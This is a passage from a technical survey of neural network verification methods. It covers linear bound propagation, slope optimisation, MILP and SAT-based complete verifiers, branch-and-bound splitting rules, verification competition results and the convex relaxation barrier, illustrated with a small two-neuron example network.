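with the first term to the left of 0 and the second to the right. The formula is linear in α, so the best slope is always at one end: 1 if u is larger than |l|, and 0 if it is smaller. DeepPoly also adapts its lower line in this way.

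CROWN certified radii 26% larger than Fast-Lin did on a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, and about 20% larger on a four-layer digit classifier. CROWN took roughly twice as long to run. On the CIFAR-10 network, with the change to each pixel bounded, it took 16.7 seconds, compared with 9.0 for Fast-Lin.

A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the output. Give the small network a second output, a2 − a1. Its true minimum is −2, at x1 = x2 = 1. Here a2 has a positive coefficient and gets its lower line, while a1 gets its upper line:

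a2 − a1 ≥ α·z2 − z1/2 − 1 = (α − 0.5)·x1 − (α + 0.5)·x2 − 1.

Over the square, this gives −2 for every α from 0 to 0.5 and −1 − 2α for larger slopes, down to −3 at α = 1. The area is 2 for every slope because u = −l = 2, so the area rule can't distinguish slopes that give the exact minimum, −2, from slopes that give a looser bound. Zhang and colleagues break the tie by choosing slope 1, which gives −3. Fast-Lin, the older method, uses slope 0.5 and finds the exact minimum here.

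The bound of −3 comes from a different corner, x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. There z2 is −2, and the lower line of slope 1 allows a2 to be −2 although the neuron outputs 0. At the true worst case, z2 is 0 and every permitted lower line is exact. A good slope therefore depends on which inputs come closest to violating the property, and a rule that uses only l and u cannot account for this.

### Optimising the slopes

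α-CROWN, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats the slopes as parameters. Backward substitution consists of operations that machine-learning software can differentiate, so the software can compute how the final bound changes with each α. Gradient ascent then raises the bound, and any α that leaves the interval from 0 to 1 moves back to its nearest end. (Their formula for the lower bound shows a minimum over α where a maximum is needed.) In the example with a2 − a1, starting at slope 1 with a step size of 0.1, the slope goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the bound rises from −3 to −2.6, −2.2 and −2.

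How α-CROWN's bound compares with an LP's depends on the neuron bounds l and u. If both methods use the same fixed l and u, α-CROWN's bound cannot be tighter than the LP's, because choosing its slopes amounts to choosing the LP's multipliers. The best slopes give the same bound as the LP, but gradient ascent may not find them, since the bound is generally not concave in the slopes of several layers together.

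But l and u also come from backward substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. α-CROWN can improve l and u at the same time as the final bound, which an LP cannot do because treating l and u as variables would make its constraints nonlinear.

A third neuron in the small network shows the difference. Let

z3 = a2 − a1 + 2, a3 = max(0, z3), v = 4.1 − a3,

and suppose that v must stay above 0. In truth z3 lies between 0 and 4, so the neuron is never off and v is at least 0.1. With slope 1 in the first layer, backward substitution bounds z3 only between −1 and 5. The third neuron then looks unstable and gets the upper line a3 ≤ 5·(z3 + 1)/6. An LP with these fixed bounds finds that z3 can reach 4, which allows a3 = 4.17 and v = −0.07, so it fails to prove the property. Once α-CROWN has lowered the first-layer slopes to 0.5 or less, the bounds on z3 become 0 and 4. The third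 neuron needs no relaxation, and substitution gives v ≥ 0.1.

An LP given the improved bounds would also return 0.1, as would one that computed the bounds on z3 with further LPs. α-CROWN's advantage is over verifiers that take neuron bounds from a quick method and solve an LP only at the end, which Xu and colleagues say was usual at the time. In their illustration, α-CROWN soon gave a tighter bound than such an LP, and a new LP with the optimised neuron bounds gave a slightly tighter one still.

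Optimising the slopes on a GPU can reportedly be ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP. The equivalence with the LP no longer holds when a verifier splits neurons into on and off cases, because plain backward substitution leaves out the inequality that defines each case. β-CROWN adds multipliers for these inequalities.

### Large networks and GPUs

For a network with m layers of n neurons, bounding all the neurons in one layer requires one n × n matrix multiplication for each earlier layer. Each multiplication takes about n³ operations, and every layer needs its own backward pass, so the total work grows as m²·n³.

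On an ordinary implementation this becomes prohibitively slow. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly needed about 40 hours to analyse one image on ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. To reduce this time, the paper proposes dividing the network into blocks and summarising each one, so that substitution can cross a block in one step.

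GPUs, however, are good at matrix multiplication, and the neurons of one layer do not depend on each other's bounds. Müller and colleagues built a GPU version of DeepPoly, called GPUPoly. It also uses the structure of convolutional layers, where each neuron depends only on a small window of the layer before. In their example, a neuron's expression involves a 3 × 3 window one layer back and a 4 × 4 window two layers back. GPUPoly stores and multiplies only the coefficients inside the window. Versions built on standard matrix routines also stored the zeros outside it and ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

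Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that GPU bound propagation has since become the standard basis for verifying networks. They use it to verify a network that controls a physical system. As Scheibler and colleagues did for the cart, they copy the network and the equations of motion once per time step. They then propagate linear bounds through the whole chain of copies, which preserves the dependence between steps. They bound each nonlinear term in the equations with a lower and an upper plane with adjustable slopes, as in SLiR, so gradient ascent can tune the bounds on the equations and the network together.

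## Getting an exact answer by splitting cases

If a relaxation is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can split the problem into cases and relax each one separately. For ReLU networks, the obvious split is on whether a neuron is active or inactive, because fixing the state replaces that neuron's triangle relaxation with an exact description. A verifier that keeps splitting is complete, since fixing the state of every unstable neuron leaves an ordinary LP. The difficulty is reaching a verdict long before examining all 2^n combinations of states for n unstable neurons.

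### A 0/1 variable for each neuron

A MILP can describe all the cases together. Give each unstable neuron a variable s, where 1 means on and 0 means off, and require

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·s

a ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

If s = 0, the first and third constraints force a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth has no effect, because z − l is never negative. If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints give a = z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third has no effect because z never exceeds u. Stable neurons don't need the variable s.

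A MILP solver begins by letting every s take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an LP. For a given z, raising s loosens the third constraint and tightens the fourth, so the upper limit on a is highest where their right-hand sides are equal. They are equal at s = (z − l)/(u − l), where both are u·(z − l)/(u − l). That is the upper line of the triangle, so the solver's first LP is Ehlers's relaxation, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. If this LP doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a neuron, fixes its s at 0 in one copy of the problem and at 1 in another, and continues with both.

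Max-pooling takes one 0/1 variable per input. For d = max(c1, ..., ck), Tjeng and colleagues require s1 + ... + sk = 1 and, for every i,

d ≥ ci,

d ≤ ci + (1 − si)·(ui' − li),

where ui' is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. The input with si = 1 then has to equal d. They drop any input whose upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound.

In the ReLU constraints, l and u serve as big-M constants, which are numbers large enough to make a constraint harmless when s switches it off. Several early verifiers used −M and M in their place, for some M known to be large enough. The MILP is still correct, but its first LP is looser, because the upper line becomes a ≤ (z + M)/2. In the small network this gives

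a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + M = x1 + M ≤ 1 + M.

With M = 2, the sum is at most 3, as with the triangles. With M = 10, the LP allows a sum of 11 and gives y a lower bound of only −8.5, much looser than the −1.5 from interval arithmetic. If M is too small, the solver could miss real counterexamples. For example, with M = 1, the constraints would exclude every input at which z1 or z2 exceeds 1.

### Splitting the small network

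The triangles alone prove only y ≥ −0.5 on the square. Splitting on the first neuron, and then on the second where necessary, gives these LPs:

| Case | Description of the neurons | Largest a1 + a2 | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | two triangles | 3 | −0.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | a1 = 0, triangle for a2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | a1 = z1, triangle for a2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | a1 = z1, a2 = z2 | 2 | 0.5 |
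| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | a1 = z1, a2 = 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Splitting on z1 alone is not enough. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the LP still allows x1 = x2 = 1, where a1 is 2 and the triangle relaxation permits a2 = 1 even though z2 is 0. After the second split, three cases cover the square, and y ≥ 0.5 holds in each, which is the exact minimum.

The search did not need to split the case z1 ≤ 0 any further. This saves no work in a network this small, because the search solved five LPs and trying all four on/off patterns takes four. In a larger network, closing a case early can rule out an enormous number of combinations. Loose constants remove this advantage. With M = 10, the case z1 ≤ 0 gives only y ≥ −3.5, so the solver has to split it too, and the search takes seven LPs.

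### The first MILP verifiers

Cheng and colleagues encoded each ReLU with its own big-M constant and six inequalities, two of which follow from the other four. They compared three ways of setting up the MILP for the CPLEX solver:

- Use M = 10,000 for every neuron.
- Compute a separate M for each neuron by interval arithmetic.
- Compute tighter bounds by solving a small MILP for each neuron, which covers only a few preceding layers, and tell CPLEX to split neurons in early layers first.

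The small MILPs within a layer are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. Each has to run to optimality, because the best solution found so far is not a bound. Splitting starts with the early layers because their neurons influence all the later ones.

The test questions concerned digit classifiers with 100 or 200 hidden neurons. For a given image and a perturbation limit, the correct class had to stay among the two most probable. A selection of the results, in seconds and with a limit of one hour:

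| Hidden neurons | Class | Perturbation limit | Result | M = 10,000 | Intervals | Small MILPs, early layers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.075 | proved | 477.8 | 186.8 | 35.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | proved | timeout | timeout | 2,015.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.025 | proved | 516.8 | 763.9 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | counterexample | 0.5 | 0.3 | 328.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.025 | proved | 0.3 | 0.3 | 18.7 |
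| 200 | 0 | 0.05 | proved | timeout | timeout | 65.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.05 | counterexample | timeout | 261.4 | 3,197.6 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.05 | undecided | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The small MILPs helped with the hard proofs but slowed everything else. Questions that CPLEX could answer in a third of a second took at least 16 seconds, because the preparation alone took that long. Intervals alone were faster on all six of the digit questions that had a counterexample. This is plausible, since tight bounds help rule out counterexamples but do little to find one. Cheng and colleagues accepted the slower easy cases because they were aiming at larger networks.

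Interval bounds had a less clear effect than expected. Of the five longer proofs that CPLEX finished both with M = 10,000 and with interval bounds, four took longer with interval bounds. This may be because commercial solvers tighten constants such as M themselves before they start.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the robustness of a whole network instead of a single image, as the smallest total change to any confidently classified input that pushes its original class out of the network's top two. The original input is now a variable too, so the constraints must describe the network's behaviour on both the original and the changed input. To speed up the search, they first solved the problem for one fixed input and gave CPLEX that solution as a starting point. A network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden neurons took at most 1.5 seconds. One with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, trained to drive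 in a traffic simulation, took 2,247 seconds with 360-fold parallelisation.

In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) used the four constraints above with a single large M for the whole network and gave the problem to the solver Gurobi. They asked whether any input from a given set can produce an output in another given set, which is the basic verification question restated.

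Lomuscio and Maganti's main example was a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It has three hidden layers of 16 neurons and returns a score for each push. Three of the four requirements held. The fourth was that when the cart is close to the left end of the track, the score for pushing right should exceed the score for pushing left by at least 10. Gurobi took less than a second to find a state that violates this, with the cart 2 units left of the centre and moving further left. They report that the controller pushes the wrong way in that state.

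They then timed the method on other networks and found that the number of 0/1 variables poorly predicted the time needed. For a network that swings up a two-link robot arm, one question with 162 such variables took 0.48 seconds and another with 192 took 47 seconds. A text classifier with 526 took 40 seconds, but the solver only had to find an input that the researchers knew existed, which is easier than a proof.

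In their 2018 work on output range analysis, Dutta, Jha and colleagues combined a MILP with gradient search to find a network's largest output. The gradient search climbs to a local maximum, and the MILP then looks for an input whose output is higher by at least a fixed amount. If it finds one, the gradient search resumes from that input. If none exists, the local maximum is within that amount of the largest output. Most of the progress comes from gradient steps, which take far less time than solving a MILP.

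### Reluplex: repairing neurons one at a time

Katz and colleagues built their solver Reluplex around the simplex method for LPs, which adjusts the values of the variables until they satisfy all the linear constraints. Reluplex treats z and a as separate variables and at first ignores the requirement that a = max(0, z). Once the linear constraints hold, it looks for a neuron whose two values do not match and changes one of them to fit the other. This can violate other constraints or create mismatches in other neurons, which Reluplex then repairs. The splitting is lazy, because Reluplex splits a neuron into an on case and an off case only if it has to repair that neuron too often.

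On the small network, a counterexample would need a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. A search for one could go like this:

- The inputs are x1 = x2 = 0, so z1 = z2 = 0, and the outputs are a1 = 2 and a2 = 0.5. Neither neuron matches.
- Moving the inputs to (1, 1) gives z1 = 2, which repairs the first neuron. The second still has z2 = 0 and a2 = 0.5.
- Moving x2 to 0.5 gives z2 = 0.5, which repairs the second neuron. But z1 is now 1.5 while a1 is 2.
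- Lowering a1 to 1.5 repairs the first neuron again. The sum has to stay at 2.5, so a2 rises to 1 and the second neuron no longer matches.

Because no counterexample exists, each repair breaks the other neuron, and only a split ends the chase.

Reluplex was orders of magnitude faster than general SMT solvers on the ACAS Xu networks, according to Ehlers. The ten properties from the Reluplex study are still used as a benchmark. The competition tests four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. Ladner and colleagues report that the original solving times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per question.

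### Planet: learning from failed cases

Ehlers's tool Planet gives the choice of neuron states to a SAT solver, MiniSat, and checks them with an LP. The search repeats these steps:

1. The SAT solver fixes the state of a neuron.
2. Planet passes intervals through the network to see whether this determines the states of other neurons. This takes much less time than an LP.
3. An LP describes the neurons with fixed states exactly, encloses the others in triangles, and includes the negated property.
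4. If the LP has no solution, no counterexample exists in this case. Planet records the combination of states as a new clause, and the SAT solver backtracks. If the LP has a solution and every state is fixed, the solution is a real counterexample.

A clause that lists all the fixed states excludes only one combination, so Planet looks for a shorter clause. It gives each fixed neuron a slack variable, which measures how far the neuron's constraints are violated, and minimises the weighted sum of the slacks. The neuron with the largest slack contributes most to the conflict, so Planet makes its constraints strict again and re-solves the LP. When the LP becomes infeasible, the fixed states of the strict neurons are enough to cause the conflict.

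Suppose that Planet has fixed the first neuron of the small network as on and the second as off. The LP has no solution, since a1 is at most 2 and a counterexample needs a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. Minimising the slacks gives 0 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. With the second neuron strict again, the LP is infeasible whatever the first one does. The new clause is simply "the second neuron is on", and it applies to the rest of the search. (In practice Planet would have proved this property before the search began, by tightening the bounds.)

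Planet can also derive a clause from an LP that has a solution. It minimises the sum of the outputs of the undecided ReLUs, and if that minimum is positive, at least one of them must be on. This condition becomes a clause, provided that the solution is also correct for the max-pooling units.

Ehlers tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network has six inputs, a layer of max-pooling units and 21 ReLUs. For each of 100 situations, he searched for the largest change in the inputs that leaves the prediction unchanged, which produced 500 verification problems. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. Adding the relaxation's inequalities made both usable, and Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet on most problems. The comparison is not quite fair, because Planet used a less optimised LP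 solver and Yices calculates with exact numbers. Still, it suggests that the relaxation contributed more to the speed than Planet's specialised search did.

The second test was a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes. Its max-pooling units have 16 inputs each, so there are 16^48·2^18 = 2^210 combinations of states (the paper gives 2^162 by mistake). Ehlers asked for an image that the network classifies as a 2 with at least a given margin over all other digits:

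| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | undecided | over 4 hours |
| 50 | no such image exists | 4 min 41 s |

The hardest questions are those near the threshold between true and false, as with Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm, and the robustness tests followed the same pattern. Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that no change of up to 8% per pixel makes the network classify a certain 3 as a 4, but at 12% it ran out of time after four hours. It took about nine minutes to prove the property for smooth noise, where the changes to neighbouring pixels may differ by at most 5%.

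### Counting only the unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues got much better results from a MILP solver by using bounds more carefully. They solved LPs only for the neurons that interval arithmetic left unstable, and skipped the lower bound if the upper bound already showed that a neuron was always off. They computed all bounds for the small box around the given image, and used separate values l and u instead of a common M. They also discarded any wrong class that, according to the bounds, could not have the highest score.

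To see how much each measure contributes, they removed them one at a time. The task was to check a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST test images, for changes of up to ε = 0.1 per pixel. Average times per image, in seconds:

| Measure removed | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total | Cases examined | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
| intervals before LPs | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
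| bounds for the small box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| separate l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

The third row uses bounds that hold for all valid images, and its total omits the 3,593 seconds it took to compute them once. The last row replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u for each neuron. Most of the additional time in the last row went into computing the bounds, probably because the LPs for later layers also contain the looser constraints, so the effect accumulates.

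With all measures in place, the solver examined no cases at all for at least half of the images. On average only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. A network with the same architecture, trained on PGD counterexamples instead of Wong and Kolter's bound, had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The total number of neurons matters much less:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Average time |
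|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained with Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Digits, larger version | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Digits, trained with PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Digits, trained with a different bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took longest, which unstable neurons alone do not explain. The method could not rule out any of the nine wrong classes in advance for this network, whereas it ruled out six or seven for the first two networks.

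For the first network in the table, Wong and Kolter had bounded the error under attack between 4.11% and 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether an attack could succeed on each test image and found the exact value, 4.38%. This took about ten hours on eight processors. For a similar network and changes of up to 0.4, PGD reached an error of 39.22%, but the exact value was 48.98%, so an attack can miss many counterexamples when the box is large.

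Their largest network had 107,496 units, several orders of magnitude more than complete verifiers had handled before. It classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and they placed its error between 77.29% and 77.60% for changes of up to 8 grey levels, but it misclassified 73% of the images even without an attack. The result shows that the method can process a network of this size when nearly all neurons are stable, but not that it can verify an accurate classifier that large.

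One of the competition's benchmarks, ReluSplitter by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, uses the same dependence to make properties harder to verify. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes or whether the property holds.

### All of these as branch and bound

The verifiers above come from different fields, but Rudy Bunel and colleagues, in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that they all follow one scheme. Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original question, and repeats:

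1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on y from a relaxation.
2. If the bound is above 0, close the case.
3. Look for a real counterexample in the case. If there is one, stop.
4. Otherwise split the case and add the parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The verifiers differ in the relaxation they use and in how they choose splits:

| Verifier | Relaxation of a case | Choice of split |
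|---|---|---|
| MILP solver | LP with fractional s | the solver's own rules |
| Reluplex | linear constraints, with mismatched neurons repaired | neurons that need too many repairs |
| Planet | LP with triangles | SAT solver, using learned clauses |
| β-CROWN | backward substitution with multipliers | an estimate of the benefit |

This view allows the parts to be swapped. For instance, a verifier can split the input region instead of fixing the states of neurons. Cutting the small network's square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 gives three boxes. If the verifier computes bounds separately for each box, the triangles allow a1 + a2 to reach at most 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, all below 2.5.

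Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel digit image would produce 2^784 boxes. PyRAT, a competition entry from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### β-CROWN: splits inside the fast bounds

Solving an LP for every case is slow, but plain backward substitution leaves out the condition that defines a case, such as z ≤ 0, so its bounds on y also cover inputs outside that case. For this reason, Xu and colleagues still needed an LP solver to settle cases in which every neuron had a fixed state.

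β-CROWN takes these conditions into account with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In a case where z ≤ 0, the product β·z is never positive, so adding it to y cannot raise y. The minimum of y + β·z over the whole box is then a valid lower bound for the case. If the neuron is on, the verifier subtracts β·z instead.

Take the small network on a narrower region, where x2 lies only between −0.5 and 0.5, and consider the case z1 ≤ 0. Here a1 = 0, and z2 lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so a2 ≤ z2/2 + 0.75. Adding β·z1 gives

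y + β·z1 ≥ 1.75 + (β − 0.5)·x1 + (β + 0.5)·x2.

With β = 0, the minimum over the region is 1, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.5. This input is outside the case because z1 is 0.5 there. With β = 0.5, x1 cancels and the minimum is 1.25, the same as the LP value with these bounds on z2.

Gradient ascent can tune β together with the slopes α, and a GPU can process many cases at once. With every neuron's state fixed, the best β gives the exact minimum for the case. If no input satisfies all the conditions of a case, the bound can grow without limit, so the case closes once the bound exceeds 0. The method therefore no longer needs the LP solver to be complete. The tool α,β-CROWN, which builds on this method, still uses MILPs for smaller networks. It first tightens the neuron bounds with α-CROWN and then passes the encoding to Gurobi, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

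A later addition discards the parts of a case that are already proved, rather than waiting to prove the whole case. In the small network, the first bound was y ≥ 0.5 − x1, which already proves the property wherever x1 is below 0.5. A verifier can remove that region and recompute the neuron bounds for the rest, where the triangles then give y ≥ 0.1 without any split. Ehlers obtained the same effect by including the negated property in the LPs. The α,β-CROWN team built a fast version called Clip-and-Verify for the 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the team's statement that Clip-and-Verify cut both problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

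### Which neuron to split

The choice of which neuron to split can change the number of cases in a proof by orders of magnitude. The simplest rules choose the neuron with the widest interval or the largest triangle, without accounting for how strongly it affects the output. Bunel and colleagues' rule BaBSR scores every neuron at once, using the coefficients from a backward pass to estimate how much splitting each one would improve the bound if everything else stayed unchanged. A slower and more accurate variant takes the few neurons with the best scores, tries splitting each one and keeps the split that improves the bound most.

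*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) objects that such rules average over the whole region, while a proof fails at a particular point. Its example has two neurons with the same influence on the output. Neuron A has a pre-activation between −2 and 18, and neuron B between −4 and 4. Suppose the relaxation's worst case lies at an input where the pre-activation is 8 for A and 0 for B. The upper line is then 1 above the neuron's true output for A and 2 above it for B. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error, although a rule based on width would choose A.

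In this example, a rule that compares the largest error anywhere in the triangle would also choose B, since that error is 1.8 for A and 2 for B. But with slightly different bounds it could choose wrongly too, because it does not use the failing point.

Li and colleagues' method, DRG-BaB, needs that point for every case. Solving an LP would give it exactly but too slowly, so they use the linear bound on the output that backward substitution has already produced. The signs of the bound's coefficients determine the corner of the box where it is smallest. If the real network violates the property at that corner, the search ends. If not, DRG-BaB measures each neuron's relaxation error there, accounting for how strongly the error pushes the output towards a violation, and splits the neuron that contributes most.

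In the small network, the bound 0.5 − x1 is lowest at x1 = 1. The bound does not depend on x2, so the method picks x2 = −1 by convention. At this corner, z1 is 0 and z2 is 2. The first neuron's upper line is 1 too high there and the second neuron's is exact, so the method splits the first, even though both neurons have the same interval. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the worst corner is (1, 1), where all the error is in the second neuron, so the method splits that one next. This reproduces the search with three final cases.

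Li and colleagues built their rule into α,β-CROWN and report that it produced smaller search trees and took less time than established rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The verifier must also choose which open case to examine next. The order matters little in proving a property, because every case has to be closed anyway. But if the property is false, the order can matter a great deal, since one good choice may lead straight to a counterexample. ACT, a 2026 competition entry from the University of New South Wales, draws on Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to choose the next case.

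### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on cloud machines of similar cost, with a time limit for each question. The best tool on a benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional share. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in July 2026, so scores from the two years are not directly comparable.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
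| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |

Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools were converging on linear bounds computed on a GPU, combined with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues found the same in 2026. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses older ideas within this design. Like Planet, it records failed combinations of neuron states as clauses, but it checks combinations with fast bounds as well as LPs. Its developers say that it runs on all benchmarks without tuning.

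Vibecheck was the surprise of 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques described so far, including optimised slopes, MILPs and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. It also came second in the extended track, which had six benchmarks that fewer teams had voted for, scoring 574 points to the winner's 600.

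α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the questions in the main track, but that share depends heavily on which questions people submit. In Konstantin Kaulen's tests of robustly trained image classifiers, it used up its 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of the questions about one wide CIFAR-10 network, trained to withstand changes of 2 grey levels. For a network of the same design trained to withstand 8 grey levels, the share was only 1.3%. But the second network is much less accurate, classifying 58% of unaltered images correctly compared with 85% for the first.

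## How much accuracy the relaxation loses

A faster solver shortens the computation but doesn't tighten the relaxation. On the small network, the triangles allow y to fall to −0.5, and an LP solver returns exactly that value. The true minimum is 0.5. The difference, here 1, is the relaxation gap.

### Where the gap comes from

A single unstable neuron can cause a gap. For example, when max-pooling is written with ReLUs, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

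The relaxation also loses accuracy when neurons share inputs, because it encloses each neuron separately. In the small network, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, and each triangle spans one of these intervals. But |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2 inside the square. A joint enclosure over the pairs (z1, z2) that can occur would limit a1 + a2 to its true maximum of 2, whereas the separate triangles allow 3. Salman and colleagues point out that the LP uses the connections between neurons when it bounds later layers, but it still builds each enclosure from a single neuron's interval.

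Depth compounds the loss, because loose bounds on one layer widen the triangles in the next and can make stable neurons look unstable.

A gap does not always cost a proof. On a box of radius r around the origin, the true minimum of y is 2.5 − 2r and the LP value is 2.5 − 3r, so the gap equals r:

| r | True minimum | LP value | Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | none, the LP proves the property |
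| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | a true property stays unproved |
| 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.4 | 1.3 | none, the property is false |

The gap matters only for radii between 0.833 and 1.25, so the certified radius is a third smaller than the true one. Over a whole test set, the loss is the share of inputs that are robust but unproved. This share depends on how many robust inputs have a true margin smaller than their gap, so the same gap can leave many more inputs unproved for one network than for another.

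### A limit that all these solvers share

Salman and colleagues showed that most fast verifiers approximate the same number. The exact problem is to minimise y subject to the affine equations and a = σ(z) for every activation function σ. A relaxation replaces a = σ(z) by

L(z) ≤ a ≤ U(z) for z between l and u,

where L is a convex function below σ and U is a concave function above it. The tightest L and U are the lower and upper boundaries of the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle for a ReLU. With these choices and fixed bounds l and u, the theorem states that three values are equal:

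- the minimum of the relaxed problem
- the best bound from the dual of the relaxed problem
- the best bound from the dual of the original problem, which keeps a = σ(z) exactly

The theorem requires that L and U have bounded slopes between l and u, and that no pre-activation feeds more than one output of the same nonlinear layer. Both conditions hold for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers, and for max-pooling with windows that do not overlap.

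The dual of the original problem gives the same bound as the dual of the relaxed problem, even though it never replaces σ. With the multipliers fixed, the original dual minimises μ·z − λ·σ(z) separately for each neuron, with z between l and u. The relaxed dual has the same terms, but with U in place of σ where λ is positive and L where λ is negative. This substitution does not change the minimum. For positive λ, the expression is at least m for every z in the range exactly when the line (μ·z − m)/λ lies on or above σ. A line lies on or above σ exactly when it lies on or above U, because U is the smallest concave function above σ. The two duals therefore agree for every choice of multipliers, including the best one. For example, for a ReLU between −2 and 2 with μ = 0.4 and λ = 1, both minima are −1.2.

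The remaining step is to show that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same value. The textbook proof for convex problems needs a point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly, and sometimes no such point exists. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is always −1 but its proved bounds are −1 and 1, then L and U are both 0 at −1, so no value lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues instead prove that a small change to the constraints can lower the minimum by at most a constant times the size of the change, which is enough to show that the two values are equal.

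Fast-Lin, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's dual and Dvijotham and colleagues' dual therefore cannot give tighter bounds than the LP with the best single-neuron enclosures. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Optimising the neuron bounds, as α-CROWN does, does not cross the barrier if the LP's own neuron bounds are the tightest that LPs can give. Case splits, joint enclosures of several neurons and Ehlers's trick of adding the negated property do cross it. Ehlers's trick proved the small network's property with triangles alone.

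### What the limit costs in practice

Salman and colleagues computed the barrier exactly with their procedure LP-ALL, which solves two LPs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each wrong class. They estimated that checking ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons would take one machine about 11 days. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

They compared LP-ALL with the fast version of Wong and Kolter's dual, which picks its multipliers by a fixed rule, and with Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier. The measure is the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies somewhere within the box of radius ε. Counterexamples give a lower bound on it and proofs give an upper bound. These results are for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

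| Training | ε | Error without attack | Robust error at least (MILP) | At most, MILP | At most, LP-ALL | At most, fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| on PGD counterexamples | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| on PGD counterexamples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
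| on the dual bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| on the dual bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, solving every LP exactly lowers the upper bound by about 10 percentage points, but the bound is still too high by much more than that. The MILP solver proved robustness for at least 27% of the test images that LP-ALL could not certify.

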